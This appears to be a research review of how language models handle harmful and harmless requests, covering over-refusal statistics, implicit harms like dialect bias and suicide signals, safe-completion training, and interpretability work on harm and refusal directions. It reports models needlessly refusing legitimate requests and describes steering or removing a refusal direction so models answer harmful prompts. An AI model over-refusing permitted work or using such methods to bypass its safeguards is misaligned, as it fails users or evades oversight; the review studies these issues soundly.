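Suppose a model refuses every request that contains an alarming word and answers all the others. Suppose also that 95 percent of harmful requests about violence contain such a word, along with 20 percent of harmless requests on the subject. For fraud, the shares are 40 and 2 percent. The model makes these errors:

| Category | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
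|---|---|---|
| Violence | 5% | 20% |
| Fraud | 60% | 2% |

The model applies the same rule to violence and fraud, refusing prompts based on their wording rather than their meaning. This rule causes it both to miss harmful requests about fraud and to refuse harmless ones about violence. A test with only harmful prompts would not detect the needless refusals, so it would suggest that safety training had worked for violence and failed for fraud. A developer who then added more refusals to fix the missed fraud could easily make the needless refusals about violence worse.

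*Which Words a Model Fears* suggests which categories would benefit from such a rule. The researchers added each of 71,583 words to harmless prompts and measured how far it moved Qwen3.5-4B's internal state in the direction associated with refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the strongest effects, and words for weapons and hacking had weaker ones. Released models also tend to refuse hate speech and sexual crimes most reliably. Fraud and bad financial advice have little vocabulary of their own, since a swindler and an honest salesman both write about customers, payments and deadlines.

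This could help explain why the models trained by Kumar and colleagues gave no harmful responses about child sexual abuse after so few examples. But adult sexual content also has a distinctive vocabulary, and those models still failed on 19.3 percent of the test prompts in that category. Developers of released models have probably also trained hardest on hate speech and sexual crimes, which would produce the same pattern without a shortcut.

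*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also provides direct evidence against the simple rule. The model refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. Wording mattered only for harmless prompts, where the model refused 59 percent of those that sounded alarming and 8 percent of those that didn't. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection that mostly states the harm outright, so the model had many cues besides individual words. Relying on alarming words should cause more errors where the harm is harder to see.

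### Synthetic pairs and small models

The strongest paired results come from artificial prompts. GPT-4o wrote both the harmless partners and the refusal triggers, and a request built around a list of sensitive words may not resemble anything a person would type. Of the partners that Liu and colleagues checked, a human expert judged 98.67 percent harmless. The model should have answered those requests, but the check doesn't measure how often users send similar ones. XSTest's questions are handwritten, but each is a single short sentence.

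The training experiments also used small models, of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and often only a few hundred safety examples. The near-total failure on the harmless prompt in each pair may therefore reflect crude safety training more than the behavior of the systems most people use. Current models very rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older tests such as XSTest, which supports that view, although developers may have fixed those particular mistakes without removing the underlying tendency.

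Larger models don't necessarily over-refuse less. *RefusalBench* found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent of biology requests designed to be legitimate, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.8 percent, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 4.3 percent. Companies may have set stricter rules on biology for their most capable models, and without matched pairs it's impossible to tell whether the refusals come from such a policy or from a reaction to wording. GPT-5.5 refused 51.9 percent of borderline requests, slightly less than its rate for legitimate ones. A policy that tracked risk would produce the opposite order, but a blanket restriction on certain kinds of biological design could explain the reversal, which came from four design-oriented fields.

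## Openly stated harm compared with implied harm

If models respond partly to alarming words, they should fail more often when a request only implies a harm than when it states one. Several groups of researchers have looked for such a gap, but they use "implicit harm" to mean four different things:

| Meaning | Example | Why the words don't show the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bias shown through association | A model suggests a worse job for an applicant who writes in dialect | The suggestion looks reasonable until someone compares it with another applicant's |
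| Intent left unstated | A man asks how to locate a phone, which belongs to an ex-wife who is hiding from him | The user leaves out the purpose |
| Danger that depends on the user's situation | Someone recovering from anorexia asks for a 900-calorie meal plan | The same answer is safe for many other people |
| Dual-use information | A student asks how long a pesticide stays poisonous in water | The user may be honest, but a detailed answer would also help a poisoner |

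Different kinds of implied harm can require opposite behavior from a model. It has to draw conclusions about the user from small clues to notice that a dieting question comes from someone with anorexia. But it must not act on conclusions it draws from two job applicants' dialects if it is to treat them equally. Results for one kind of implied harm are therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Stereotypes triggered by dialect

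The first clear case of a gap between open and implied harm concerned racial bias. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and paired them with translations into standard American English, such as "I am so happy" for "I be so happy". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence about its writer and compared the probabilities a model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "brilliant". Because the prompts never mention race, any difference comes from the dialect. They also used unpaired tweets, which are less controlled but more realistic, since people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

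To measure overt stereotypes, the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly. They then compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, meaning people's ratings of its responses. The table shows how favorable the most strongly associated adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Stereotype | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (the prompt names African Americans) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
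| Covert (the prompt contains only the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt adjectives changed from words like "aggressive" and "loud" to "brilliant" and "passionate", but the covert ones still included "lazy" and "dirty". The small covert improvement could easily be due to chance. With 18 measurements in total, the test could have missed a covert improvement of up to about 0.6 points, but even that would be less than half the overt gain.

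Hofmann and colleagues think the gap exists because few people recognize prejudice about dialect. Developers filter openly racist text out of training data, and human raters mark it down, but both miss prejudice about dialect. If they are right, the safety examples didn't cover dialect, and what the model learned about openly mentioned race didn't transfer to it. GPT-3.5 also had other training that GPT-3 lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

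Larger models predicted text in African American English better and showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones, but their covert prejudice was stronger. This may be because they were better at picking up what the dialect implies about a speaker.

The researchers also had models decide hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a short text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of those who used African American English and 22.8 percent of those who used standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. No court decides cases this way, and the averages include models as old as GPT-2, from 2019, but these decisions are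 closer to real harm than a list of adjectives is.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether newer models treat users differently depending on whether they state their identity or only imply it. They gave 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics to Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

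Qwen never refused. Gemma gave evasive replies to about 29 percent of the prompts from the self-described Black user, compared with 5 percent of those in African American English, 1 percent of those in Singapore English, and 4 percent of those in standard English without a biography. The biography therefore made the difference, not the dialect, although Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets users past the model's safety filters.

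It's also doubtful that safety filters caused most of these replies. Of 1,743 failures to do the task, only 38 were outright refusals. In many of the others, Gemma asked for the full prompt, which is a natural response to half a sentence. Changing "White" to "Black" in the biography raised the failure rate by 7.5 percentage points, which is better evidence of bias.

Responses to the dialect prompts were slightly more negative, by about 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small effect rests on a single instruction per dialect. The one in African American English opens with "Yo", so the model may have been responding to the casual tone. The study measured how models answer a speaker, not how they judge one, as Hofmann and colleagues did.

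### "Black" and "white" as races or colors

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Llama 3 70B released by Meta, a base model straight from pretraining and an aligned model that also went through post-training. This is a cleaner comparison than one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose training differed in many ways. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in matched explicit and implicit forms, with similar length, content and phrasing. An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". An implicit prompt gives the model the same four words and asks it to pair them. Other prompts use pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for guilt and innocence.

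| Test (percent of responses biased against "black") | Unbiased result | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 0 | 49.6 | 8.13 |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 50 | 64.1 | 91.4 |

After post-training, the model rejected nearly all the stereotypes when asked about them, but its word pairs matched the stereotypes more often than before. Covert bias therefore increased, whereas in the dialect result it stayed the same.

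Post-training may not have created the stronger association, though. Base models are poor at following instructions, and 49.6 percent agreement is about what guessing would produce. If the base model was also guessing on many of the pairing prompts, its score would stay near 50 percent whatever associations it had learned. Post-training could then have exposed an existing association by teaching the model to do the task.

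Sun and colleagues have a different explanation. In the pairing task, "black" and "white" could refer to races or to colors. They argue that the aligned model treats the words as colors, so it doesn't apply whatever it has learned about avoiding racial bias. The explicit questions make race more obvious.

They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching. They recorded the state at "black" or "white" while the model processed a pairing prompt. Then they gave the model a new prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or color, and put the recorded state in place of the masked word. They repeated this with states from each layer and averaged the changes in the probabilities of the two answers:

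race-blind score = average change in P(color) − average change in P(race)

If the recorded state makes "color" more likely by 0.10 and "race" less likely by 0.09, the score is 0.19. A positive score means the state carries more information about color than about race.

| Source of the recorded state | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in pairing prompts | −0.022 | 0.188 |
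| The same words, introduced as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names associated with Black or White people | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words scored almost the same as words introduced as colors. The names scored strongly negative, so the model could represent race when the context made it clear. The base model's scores leaned only slightly towards race in every case.

To test whether the missing idea of race caused the biased pairs, the researchers added it. They recorded the aligned 8B model's state at "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted it into ten consecutive layers at a time while the model did the pairing task. The share of biased pairs fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent on average, and from 90 to 57.5 percent for weapons. Changes to the early layers helped most, and changes after layer 18 made little or no difference.

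Fine-tuning worked better. Training the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race reduced biased pairs to 42.4 percent, slightly below the unbiased level. But one of the training answers describes unequal treatment of Black and White employees, so the model may have learned about discrimination as well as how to interpret the words "black" and "white".

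The choice of model is a bigger problem. The explanation is meant for a model that rejects openly stated stereotypes but reproduces them in word pairs, as the 70B model does. The 8B model, which supplied all the patching and intervention results, still agreed with 61.1 percent of the explicit stereotypes. It may have failed to read the words clearly as races there too, since its race-blind score on the explicit prompts was close to zero. If so, the explanation could still hold for the 8B model, but nobody has shown that the 70B model works the same way.

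Word pairs may also be a poor measure of harm in use. When the prompts said that "black" and "white" were colors, the aligned 70B model still gave the biased answer 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as without the hint. English has many negative expressions with "black" that have nothing to do with people, such as "black mood", and many revolvers are black. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colors, the model paired the Black names with the negative words only 38.5 percent of the time.

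Sun and colleagues count a pair as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will see, but a pair that meets it doesn't establish that the model would treat a Black applicant or patient worse. The job and court decisions in the dialect study are better evidence on that point, even though they are hypothetical, because the model has to judge a person.

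### Risky words and bad intentions

The most direct evidence on users who want something harmful but don't use harmful words comes from a training experiment in *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides harmful prompts into three groups. Explicit prompts contain a risky term, such as a slur or the name of a banned drug, but no bad intention. Implicit prompts show a bad intention, such as an insult or an attempt to incite someone, without risky terms. Mixed prompts have both.

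They trained Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO on about 260,000 general examples and 14,000 safety examples, of which 10,000 were explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed. They also tried a version of DPO that concentrates on the parts of a response that matter most for safety. The table shows the percentage of safe responses:

| Prompts | Before | DPO | Modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 56.9 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
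| Implicit | 64.9 | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| Mixed | 57.5 | 79.7 | 88.8 |

The model improved far more on implicit prompts than on explicit ones, although it was trained on less than a third as many of them. In further tests, training on more than 3,000 implicit examples brought little extra benefit. Training on explicit examples also made responses to implicit prompts safer at first, so some of the safety training transferred between the groups.

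Tan and colleagues think the model lacked knowledge. In one of their explicit prompts, a user mentions good online reviews of phenazepam, a sedative, and asks about trying it. A model without information about the drug may treat it like any other medicine, and it won't learn what phenazepam is from safety examples about other drugs. When the researchers let the model look up information and check its own answer, safe responses to explicit prompts rose from 72.9 to 90.1 percent. They added both aids at once, so the extra knowledge may not account for the whole gain.

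These results are compatible with the idea that models rely on alarming words, because Tan and colleagues' labels don't depend on whether a prompt contains such words. They would call an open insult implicit if it contained no slur. The name of an obscure drug counts as explicit, even though anyone who doesn't recognize it would miss the danger.

Some of the explicit failures also depend on which responses the test accepts. In one example, someone uses a slur for a drug user and asks how to stay safe, and the researchers accept only a refusal. Many developers would want the model to give safety advice without repeating the slur. Other prompts concern events that are politically sensitive in China.

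### Indirect signs of suicide risk

People who are thinking about suicide often don't say so. They may write about being a burden or losing interest in the future, and a chatbot that responds only to the word "suicide" will miss many of them.

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,308 artificial messages that implied suicidal thoughts without stating them. A language model turned thoughts of death into indirect images, such as staring at a blank screen, and set them in situations such as a factory closure. A message entered the test only if two people agreed that it contained suicidal thoughts. To pass, a response had to avoid making the user feel worse, offer more than general reassurance and encourage the user to seek support from other people. GPT-4 graded the responses and passed 35.8 percent of those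 from Llama 3.1 70B and 85.7 percent of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Li and colleagues conclude that models can handle open statements but struggle with indirect ones. However, they didn't test open versions of the same messages, so a demanding standard could partly explain the low scores.

In a second, more informative condition, the researchers told the models that the user had been expressing existential concerns and told them to respond carefully. Harmful responses became less common in seven of the eight models, falling from 20.3 to 10.5 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. But the share of responses that passed also fell in six models, including from 60.8 to 34.3 percent in DeepSeek-R1. The hint mostly reduced harmful responses without making the models better at helping.

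*Between Help and Harm* (2025) sorted more than 2,000 messages from 12 public datasets into six kinds of mental health crisis. All the models it tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied heavily on stock replies.

Another group of tests uses questions that clinicians have ranked by risk. *Beyond Simulations* reports how often three OpenAI models directly answered such questions:

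| Clinicians' rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (5 questions) | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high risk (6 questions) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

The models almost always avoided answering the most dangerous questions directly, except for one that GPT-5.1 usually answered, but they answered directly much more often when questions were one risk level lower. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, found a similar pattern in earlier models, which mostly agreed with clinicians about the highest and lowest risks but misjudged those in between.

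The questions differ in how dangerous they are, which isn't the same as how openly they express the danger, so this isn't clear evidence of a gap between open and implied harm. A direct answer can also be the right one. Chatbots don't always do better when the danger is plain. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, cites research in which they sometimes offered crisis resources in lower-risk cases and missed more obvious cases of high risk.

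A chatbot can also score well on safety because the test contained no signs of risk for it to miss. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, clinical experts gave 44 of 48 conversations with simulated patients the highest rating for safety. The profiles of the severely depressed patients included suicidality, but none of these patients disclosed it, so the chatbot never used its crisis procedure.

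*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with 100 simulated users, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. The researchers assigned the users' other characteristics at random, including how they disclose their thoughts. Each user can talk with a chatbot for up to 30 turns, long enough to mention something important in passing. The researchers ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. Their main results are scores for five aspects of the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it detects a possible risk and asks about it. Among users at the same level of risk, comparing those who disclose openly with those who disclose indirectly would give a much better estimate of the gap than the studies above.

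Other dangers besides suicide also depend on the user's condition. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* describes a test with 79 statements that suggest psychosis, such as suspicious or grandiose ideas, and 79 neutral ones of similar length. Clinicians rated the responses, and for the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the neutral ones. An agreeable reply to a psychotic statement can do harm even though the user has asked for nothing dangerous.

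Sometimes a model responds to signs of risk, but badly. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-2-32b, an open model. According to Sentio, the organization behind the research, 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients and revealed seven risk factors one at a time, including hopelessness and an earlier suicide attempt. They put each factor into their own words, so the results don't depend on one phrasing, and annotated 829 responses.

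As the signs of risk added up, the model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. A test that counts refusals as safe could score this as an improvement. Judd and colleagues tested only one model, but their result is a reason to doubt that more refusals would solve the problem of implied harm.

### Judging the answer instead of the apparent intent

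Refusal training has a similar weakness with dual-use questions. It teaches a model to decide whether the user means harm, which the question often doesn't reveal. As a result, o3 answered one version of the firing-circuit question and refused the other. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, which is based on what the response would enable someone to do.

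The model first learns three kinds of response from examples: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1. A response can count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining the risk or suggesting a safer option.

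Suppose the full firing-circuit calculation scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, and a refusal that directs the user to fireworks standards might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model earns the most reward by giving as much help as the rules allow, whatever it concludes about the user. GPT-5, which had this training, declined to give the numbers even for the version that o3 had answered. It recommended safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

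This suits dual-use questions because the danger is in the details of the answer, where a grader can see it. It should help less with the other kinds of implied harm. A 900-calorie meal plan looks acceptable unless the conversation reveals the user's eating disorder. A grader that sees one hiring recommendation at a time can't tell whether the applicant's dialect affected it.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models meant to differ only in the type of safety training. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model sort them into benign, dual-use and malicious. The model with safe-completion training was safer on the dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, although it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were also over a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to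 4.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent.

The gain in safety didn't extend to every dual-use subject. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, where most dangerous questions are dual-use, the two models were equally safe, and the new method only made the safe responses more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on the same prompts. Of its unsafe responses, 14.7 percent posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent for o3. But GPT-5 Thinking is a more capable model with different training data, so safe-completion training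 may explain only part of the difference.

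## What model internals show about shared and category-specific harm

A model that writes a phishing email may have failed to detect the harm in the request, or it may have detected it and complied anyway. The output is the same either way, but the first failure calls for training data that teaches the model to recognize phishing, and the second for data that teaches it to decline. The Llama model that took "black" and "white" for colors seems to have failed in the first way. Researchers try to tell the two failures apart by examining what happens inside a model between the request and the reply.

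### Activations and directions

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A model with seven or eight billion parameters has roughly 4,000 activations per token in each layer.

Imagine a layer with only two. Two requests for racist posts have the activations (5, 3) and (7, 5), and two harmless requests on the same subject have (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (6, 4) for the harmful requests and (2, 2) for the harmless ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives a harm direction:

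(6, 4) − (2, 2) = (4, 2)

This is a difference-of-means direction. A new prompt's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. A prompt at (5, 4) scores 5 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 28. The harmful average scores 32 and the harmless average 12, so the new prompt looks harmful.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs and observing how the output changes. Steering provides stronger evidence than a classifier, because a difference that a classifier finds in the activations may have no effect on the model's output.

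Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, was enough to control refusal (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). Strengthening this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. One natural interpretation was that the direction represented harm itself.

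*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark where the reply begins. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last of these added tokens. At the end of the request, harmful prompts that the model answered resembled harmful prompts it refused. Just before the reply, they resembled harmless prompts it answered. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless prompts at the first position and refused harmful prompts at the second. The first position therefore seems to reflect the harm in the request, and the second what the model is about to do. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harm direction and the refusal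 direction was only about 0.1.

In the steering test, the model read that a user wanted to make a cake and had to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The result for the harm direction is more convincing, because a direction that merely triggered refusals should have pushed the model towards "No". The refusal direction is harder to interpret. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, it produced "No" even when the user wanted to make a bomb, so it may promote negative words whatever the question. When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way.

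If the two signals are separate, a model can detect that a prompt is harmful and still answer it. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger score at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer.

However, "recognizing" harm may mean less than the word suggests. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated the comparison in 15 open models, using prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that merely reflected a model's own decision would tend to be higher for the prompts that model refused. The scores depended little on which model had refused when measured at the end of the request, but followed each model's own decision when measured just before the reply. This confirms the separation that Zhao and colleagues found.

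But the harm signal weakened when the prompts were reworded or framed persuasively. On these prompts, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs ranked harm better than Zhao and colleagues' original method in all 15 models. More elaborate activation classifiers only matched classifiers that used a general-purpose summary of the text. At the same false-alarm rate, signals taken just before the reply caught 44 percent of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32 percent. Those signals mostly reflected the model's decision, though, including hedged or partial refusals that the automatic count had missed.

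Here, a model "recognizes" harm if its activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. That separation may depend on little more than the prompts' subject and wording.

Refusal may also depend on different things in different model families. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, identified a small set of directions that separate moral text from neutral text, then copied increasingly large parts of this moral content from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs, inside the open model OLMo-3. OLMo-3's moral judgments responded more as the copied part grew, but its refusals responded no more than they had to a single harm direction. A less thorough version of the test suggested that Llama 3.1's refusals do draw on broader moral content.

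OLMo-3's moral directions formed during pretraining, and later training rotated them without rebuilding them. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest precursor in the pretrained model. At least in OLMo-3, post-training seems to have added refusal to moral knowledge the model already had.

### One harm direction or many

Safety training should carry over easily between categories if a model represents all harms in the same way. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hate. Each classifier defines a direction in the model's activation space. In every layer but one, a single shared direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the combined squared length of all 55 directions.

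This probably exaggerates how much the harms have in common. The harmless examples all came from Alpaca, so all 55 classifiers could rely on the same differences in format and subject between Alpaca's ordinary instructions and the harmful questions. Average accuracy was 90 percent on similar prompts but 65 percent on prompts from other collections. Shah and colleagues also removed each classifier's direction from the activations and trained a new classifier on what was left. The new classifiers were still accurate, so a single direction doesn't hold all the information about a harm.

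In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace show how well wording alone can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They computed directions for seven harm categories at 39 points in the training of OLMo 3, again using harmless prompts from Alpaca. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even at the start, before the model had learned anything. When the researchers had the test prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, the early scores for some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

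With that caution, the seven directions never merged into one. The directions for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the direction for harm in general. The privacy direction stayed far from it, and the hate speech direction was somewhat closer. The privacy and hate speech directions both moved slightly toward general harm during supervised fine-tuning, as one would expect if safety examples teach a model to treat different harms alike. But supervised fine-tuning also taught the model to follow instructions in general, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

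### What is left after subtracting general harm

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* avoided the problem with Alpaca by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar subject and form. In one pair, both prompts are requests for a plan for a hidden indoor farm, one for illegal cannabis and the other for tomatoes. The study used 100 pairs for each of 11 categories and another 100 drawn from all of them. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

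For each category, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction at the last token of the request. They computed a general harm direction from the mixed set in the same way, then subtracted the part that each category shared with it:

remainder = v − (v · g) × g

Here v is the category's direction, g is the general harm direction scaled to length 1, and v · g means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the general direction is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so g is (0.6, 0.8). For the hate direction in the earlier example, v · g = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. The shared part is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), and subtracting it from (4, 2) leaves (1.6, −1.2). This remainder is at right angles to the general direction, so a detector of general harm would score it zero.

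The remainder might contain only the subject of a category, such as race or money, or it might still carry a signal of harm. To find out, the researchers added a category's remainder to the model's activations on harmless Alpaca instructions. They then used a version of the "Certainly" or "No" question to count how often the model labeled these instructions as potentially harmful.

The remainders for hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five had little or no effect. The order of the categories was almost the same in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between pairs of models. Steering in any direction can disrupt a model, but that alone can't explain why some remainders had no effect, because the pushes were equally strong for every category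 within a model.

The researchers then added the remainders to harmless instructions without the question, to see whether the models would refuse them. Results were less similar across models in this test, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. The adult-content remainder caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

Qwen shows how far judgment and refusal can come apart:

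| Remainder added to Qwen | Rise in "could cause harm" answers | Harmless instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

These percentages fit counts of 60, 1, 5 and 7 out of 99 instructions, so the difference between the two refusal rates could easily be chance. The gap between 60 changed judgments and one refusal is too large to be chance, and it appeared even though the researchers applied the push to more tokens in the refusal test than in the judgment test. But Qwen was an extreme case. In each of the three models, the remainders that changed more judgments also tended to cause more refusals.

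Subtracting the general harm direction from a category's direction at one layer doesn't keep the two signals separate in later layers. When the researchers added the remainder at a single layer, the general harm signal in later layers usually rose more than it did when they added a random direction. A model may therefore turn some category signals into general ones as it processes the prompt.

The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, which limits what these tests can show about failures. Every direction therefore also separates refused prompts from answered ones, and none is derived from prompts that the model handled badly.

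### Shared parts in refusing and in writing harmful answers

Refusal has a large shared component. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned hate speech or crime, and others had nothing to do with harm, such as refusing questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering Gemma 2 along any of the 11 made it refuse at least 92 percent of harmful prompts and at least 92 percent of harmless ones. The main difference was in how the model refused, for instance with a moral objection or by pointing out that it isn't human. Joad and colleagues deliberately used strong steering, which makes the directions look more interchangeable than weaker steering might.

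Refusing for safety also overlaps with refusing for lack of knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 213 sets of matched prompts. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A shared tendency to refuse could explain why a model trained only to refuse political manipulation also refused most of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

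Writing a harmful answer is a separate ability, and the best evidence about it comes from disabling parts of a model to see what it can no longer do. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by setting a few parameters to zero.

They chose the parameters in three steps:

1. For each parameter, they estimated how much less likely a set of harmful responses would become if that parameter were zero.
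2. They made a similar estimate of each parameter's importance for ordinary instructions.
3. They set to zero the parameters that mattered most for the harmful responses, leaving out any that also mattered for the ordinary ones.

This removed about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The researchers then tested the models in conditions where refusals gave little or no protection, so that a low score wouldn't just reflect refusals. Harmful output fell sharply in all three main models. In five further sets of tests, the reduction ranged from 32 percent to more than 99 percent. When a damaged model couldn't refuse, it often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

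Removing other parameters of similar size didn't have this effect. The researchers also couldn't remove factual knowledge as selectively, so the method doesn't find a small set of parameters for every ability.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms depend on the same parameters. They selected parameters using prompts from one category, removed those parameters, and measured harmful output in another category. They excluded prompts that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when the two were malware and privacy. Removing the parameters selected with malware prompts also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost all the other pairings gave similar results. The parameters for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

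Once the researchers had allowed for a side effect, they found that the damaged models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with those requests. The damage also made the models more cautious, and they refused harmless questions about financial advice more often. On general tests, their performance fell most in following instructions.

Harmful output was easier to separate from useful abilities in models with safety training than in their pretrained versions. In OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage, the separation grew gradually and extended beyond refusal only from the DPO stage onward. Later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, so safety training may not account for all of the separation. But Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed no separation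 beyond refusal.

Orgad and colleagues also found shared parameters behind the spread of bad behavior from narrow training, but these differed from the parameters behind harmful answers.

### How the results fit together

The lesion study found parts of models that many harms share, and the steering tests found parts specific to particular harms. These results are compatible because the lesions changed how models write harmful answers, while the steering changed how they judge requests. A model could use the same parameters to write any forbidden instructions but different signals to detect a slur, a sexual request or an attempt to track someone. Consistent with this, Orgad and colleagues found that producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm depended on largely different parameters. However, they tested transfer between harms only for producing harmful answers, so the claim that recognition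 is more divided by category rests mainly on the steering tests.

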